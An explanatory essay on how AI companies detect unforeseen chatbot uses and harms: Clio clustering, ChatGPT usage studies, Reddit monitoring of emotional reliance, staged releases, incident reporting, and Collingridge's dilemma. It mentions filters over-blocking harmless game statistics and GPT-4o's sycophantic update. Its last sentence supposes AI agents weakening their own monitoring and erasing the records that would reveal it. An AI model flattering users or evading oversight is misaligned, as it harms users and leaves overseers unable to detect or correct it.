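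In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Clio can therefore recover topics that somebody had planned, but the test is weaker evidence that it can identify unfamiliar topics, which are the ones that matter here.

Tamkin and colleagues then ran Clio on a million real conversations. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Smaller groups used Claude to interpret dreams, model traffic flow, or run games of Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic's safety filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, presumably because the filters' designers had not considered that use.

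For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but they came from a spam network, which Anthropic banned. Clio also exposed coordinated accounts generating sexual role play and others reselling access to Claude.

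Anthropic also used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" in the months before the 2024 American elections, and after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned. Spam was also on OpenAI's list in 2019. The published cases therefore show that Clio can find known kinds of misuse that other tools miss, but they contain little evidence that it has found an important kind nobody had thought of. Anthropic may have had reasons not to publish such a case.

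Clio is especially likely to miss rare uses. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves some new kind of fraud, and the minimum group size is 50, the example given in *CLIOPATRA*. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten cases, so Clio would drop them even if it had grouped them correctly. Anthropic would need about five million conversations to expect 50 cases. Processing them would cost only about $2,400, based on Tamkin and colleagues' estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. But k-means might still scatter the 50 cases among larger groups, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't suited to finding a single extreme misuse.

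### What a fixed classification misses

In the largest published study of ChatGPT, OpenAI used a model to sort messages from about 1.5 million conversations into 24 preset topics (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of the total. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. A forecaster who thought of ChatGPT as an office tool would have missed that change.

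A fixed classification measures this kind of shift well, but it can hide a new use, as the fixed categories for sorting incidents can. If a teenager asks for help with an essay every night mainly to have someone to talk to, the classification will probably count the messages as tutoring.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues described this share as fairly small, but it amounted to nearly 50 million messages a day. The figure also doesn't show whether these messages came from many people who each sent one about a quarrel or from a few who depended on the chatbot every day.

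In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) dispute the reassuring reading of this number. They collected 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dated December 2022 to November 2025, and used software to identify recurring themes. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% to 3.0% over that period. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

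In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 Reddit posts from the following week that complained about the change, and at least 406 of them (30%) involved emotional engagement. They take the gap between 30% of complaints and about 2% of messages as some evidence that this use mattered more than its frequency suggested. The gap doesn't prove this, but the inference seems reasonable. People who had lost a companion had more reason to post than people who had lost a spelling checker, which is itself a sign of how much the companion meant to them. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the population, so neither percentage describes ChatGPT's users as a whole.

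### Could anyone have noticed sooner?

Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring system and replayed the three years of posts through it day by day. It raises one kind of alert when its themes no longer describe new posts well, and then works out a new set. It raises another when a theme someone has chosen to track becomes clearly more common. The statistical test accounts for the daily checks, so that repeated checking alone won't eventually cause a false alarm.

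The system would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic update. But this depended on which set of themes it used. The first set, from March 2023, already included using ChatGPT as a therapist but never produced an alert. Dai and colleagues think the theme, learned from a handful of early posts, was too weak to match the later ones. A system can therefore miss a use that is already on its list if people start to do it, or talk about it, in a different way.

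This was a replay, and the researchers already knew which theme would matter. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and they concede that nobody might have considered it important. An analyst in 2024 would have had to pick therapy out of dozens of themes. The warning would also not have been entirely new, because The Washington Post had run an article on AI therapy four days earlier and OpenAI had listed emotional reliance as a possible risk that August. The system could have added evidence that the use was growing.

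### Usage in 2026

The newest studies suggest that people are still finding more uses for chatbots. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants used ChatGPT for a growing range of topics and became more willing to discuss sensitive ones. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance, at 9.4%.

*From asking to doing* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported that making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT and made up 7.8% of messages. Much of the growth followed the release of a new image model in April, as one would expect when a company builds a tool for a particular use.

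In its March report on the economic use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. This doesn't show that new uses have become rare, because Anthropic matches conversations to a government catalogue of the tasks that existing jobs involve. Once most of the catalogue has appeared, new tasks must become rare, whatever people are doing. The same report found that use had become less concentrated, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months.

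The companies can also no longer see some of what people do. By June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because more of the work now consists of long tasks that Claude does by itself. In a typical chat that produces a blog post, the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times. A typical session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, contains a single human instruction, which gives an analyst far less evidence of what the user wanted. OpenAI's most recent figures, in *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 but leave out companies' accounts and its programming tool, Codex.

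Outsiders depend on the data the companies choose to release. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that the companies own most of the data on real use, though some users donate their conversations to researchers. It adds that such records are more realistic than experiments but can't easily show whether a chatbot changed somebody's behaviour.

### Releasing a product in stages

Watching users is safer if there are few of them at first. In a staged release, a developer gives a product to a small group, watches how they use it, and lets in more people only when it is satisfied. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way, and ran small pilots before allowing unfamiliar uses. It dropped the waiting list after more than a year, once it felt better able to detect misuse. It also learned about good uses. Some customers, for example, used GPT-3 to summarise large amounts of written feedback, which had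 not been feasible before.

How much can a small group reveal? If a harm affects a share $p$ of users, the chance that none of $n$ users suffers it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a company watches 1,000 early users and sees no harm, it can be fairly confident only that the harm affects fewer than 0.3% of users. Among 100 million users, that could still mean nearly 300,000 cases. If the company watches 10,000 users instead, the limit falls to 30,000.

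Relying on early users to reveal harms means assuming that they resemble later users and that the harms appear during the trial. Neither assumption is safe. Developers who apply for early access are unlike the lonely teenagers who may come later, and a short trial, like a short red-teaming exercise, will miss a dependence that grows slowly. A staged release works best for catching common harms that appear quickly.

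### Incident reports as an early warning

After release, a company can learn from reports of problems, as medicine does with drug side effects. When thalidomide was injuring babies, a doctor might see one or two cases and have no way of knowing that colleagues elsewhere had seen the same. In 1964, three years after the drug's withdrawal, Britain introduced the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects to a central office. They don't have to prove that the drug was responsible. The office looks for combinations of drug and symptom that turn up more often than expected.

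AI has no reporting scheme as well established. In 2022 OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents, and by 2026 it was publishing individual cases, though the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach late. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It defines these mostly in terms of catastrophic harm and loss of control, so it doesn't require developers to report a strange new habit among their users. A scheme meant to catch unlisted uses would need to accept reports that fit no category, as the Yellow Card does.

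### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known objection to waiting and watching comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can't foresee a technology's harmful effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are obvious, changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads. People understood the car's effects on cities only after they had rebuilt cities around it.

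Software can also become hard to change once people rely on it, even if it is easier to change than a city. OpenAI began to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it. But when it tried to retire GPT-4o itself, fifteen months after launch, so many users objected that it soon restored the model for paying customers. The code was just as easy to change in both cases, but by the time OpenAI tried to retire the model, people had built habits, and in some cases what they considered relationships, around it.

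Collingridge thought that people should choose technologies that are easy to correct, and keep alternatives available so that a mistake doesn't become permanent, rather than try harder to predict. A staged release follows this advice, since a company can withdraw a product from a thousand people far more easily than from a hundred million. Faster detection and response also help. If a harmful use affects 1,000 people when somebody notices it, and that number doubles every two months, it will affect 8,000 by the time a company responds six months later.

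Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't correct the release, because people can run the model on their own computers, where no company can see or stop what they do. Clio would not detect these uses. Investigators may still find the results, as researchers did when they counted deepfake videos on the open web, but by then the victims have been harmed. People who know that a company monitors its chatbot also have reason to take their worst uses elsewhere, so the records of a monitored service probably make misuse look rarer than it is.

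### Discoveries that do not spread

Observation also depends on somebody learning what users have found. Clinicians discover many of the new uses of medicines, but *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* (von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong, 2016) found that they usually put little effort into telling others. A doctor who finds that a drug helps with another disease can use it for their own patients straight away, but writing it up takes time and mostly benefits other doctors' patients. In the study's sample of American clinicians, efforts to tell others did help valuable discoveries to spread.

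Chatbot companies have less of this problem because they can see a use whether or not the user mentions it, but they may not recognise its value. When a nurse works out a good way to check prescriptions with a chatbot, the conversation looks much like thousands of others about medicines.

People who discover harmful uses have mixed incentives to share them. A fraudster who finds a profitable trick wants to keep it from competitors, which slows its spread but also hides it from the police. Others sell their methods, and investigators can read the advertisements.

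### Which harms can wait for evidence?

Watching early users can largely replace forecasting when a harm starts small, someone who can act on it can see it, and the early damage can be repaired. Spam, safety filters that block harmless games, and most cheating on homework meet all three conditions. Nobody needed to predict in 2019 that people would use GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products, because OpenAI could find the accounts and close them.

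Watching early users helps with fraud and emotional reliance, but it isn't enough. The first victims of a new fraud may never recover their money, though their reports can protect many more people. Emotional reliance develops slowly and in private, and some of the harm alleged in lawsuits, including suicide, can't be undone. A company also has to suspect a problem before it can measure it, as OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy showed. Even an imprecise forecast can help here by identifying what to measure.

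Sexual deepfakes are harder still, because people can make them with software on their own computers and the victim can't take a video back once it has spread. Legislators who wait for reports of abuse can limit later cases but can do very little for the people who made the reports.

Observation can't replace forecasting when the first serious case could be a catastrophe. If somebody used a model to help create a pandemic, there would be no small group of early victims to learn from. Near misses might give some warning, but a company would need safeguards in place before anyone succeeded. Observation also falls short when AI agents weaken their own monitoring, because agents that do this well also remove the records that would have revealed it.
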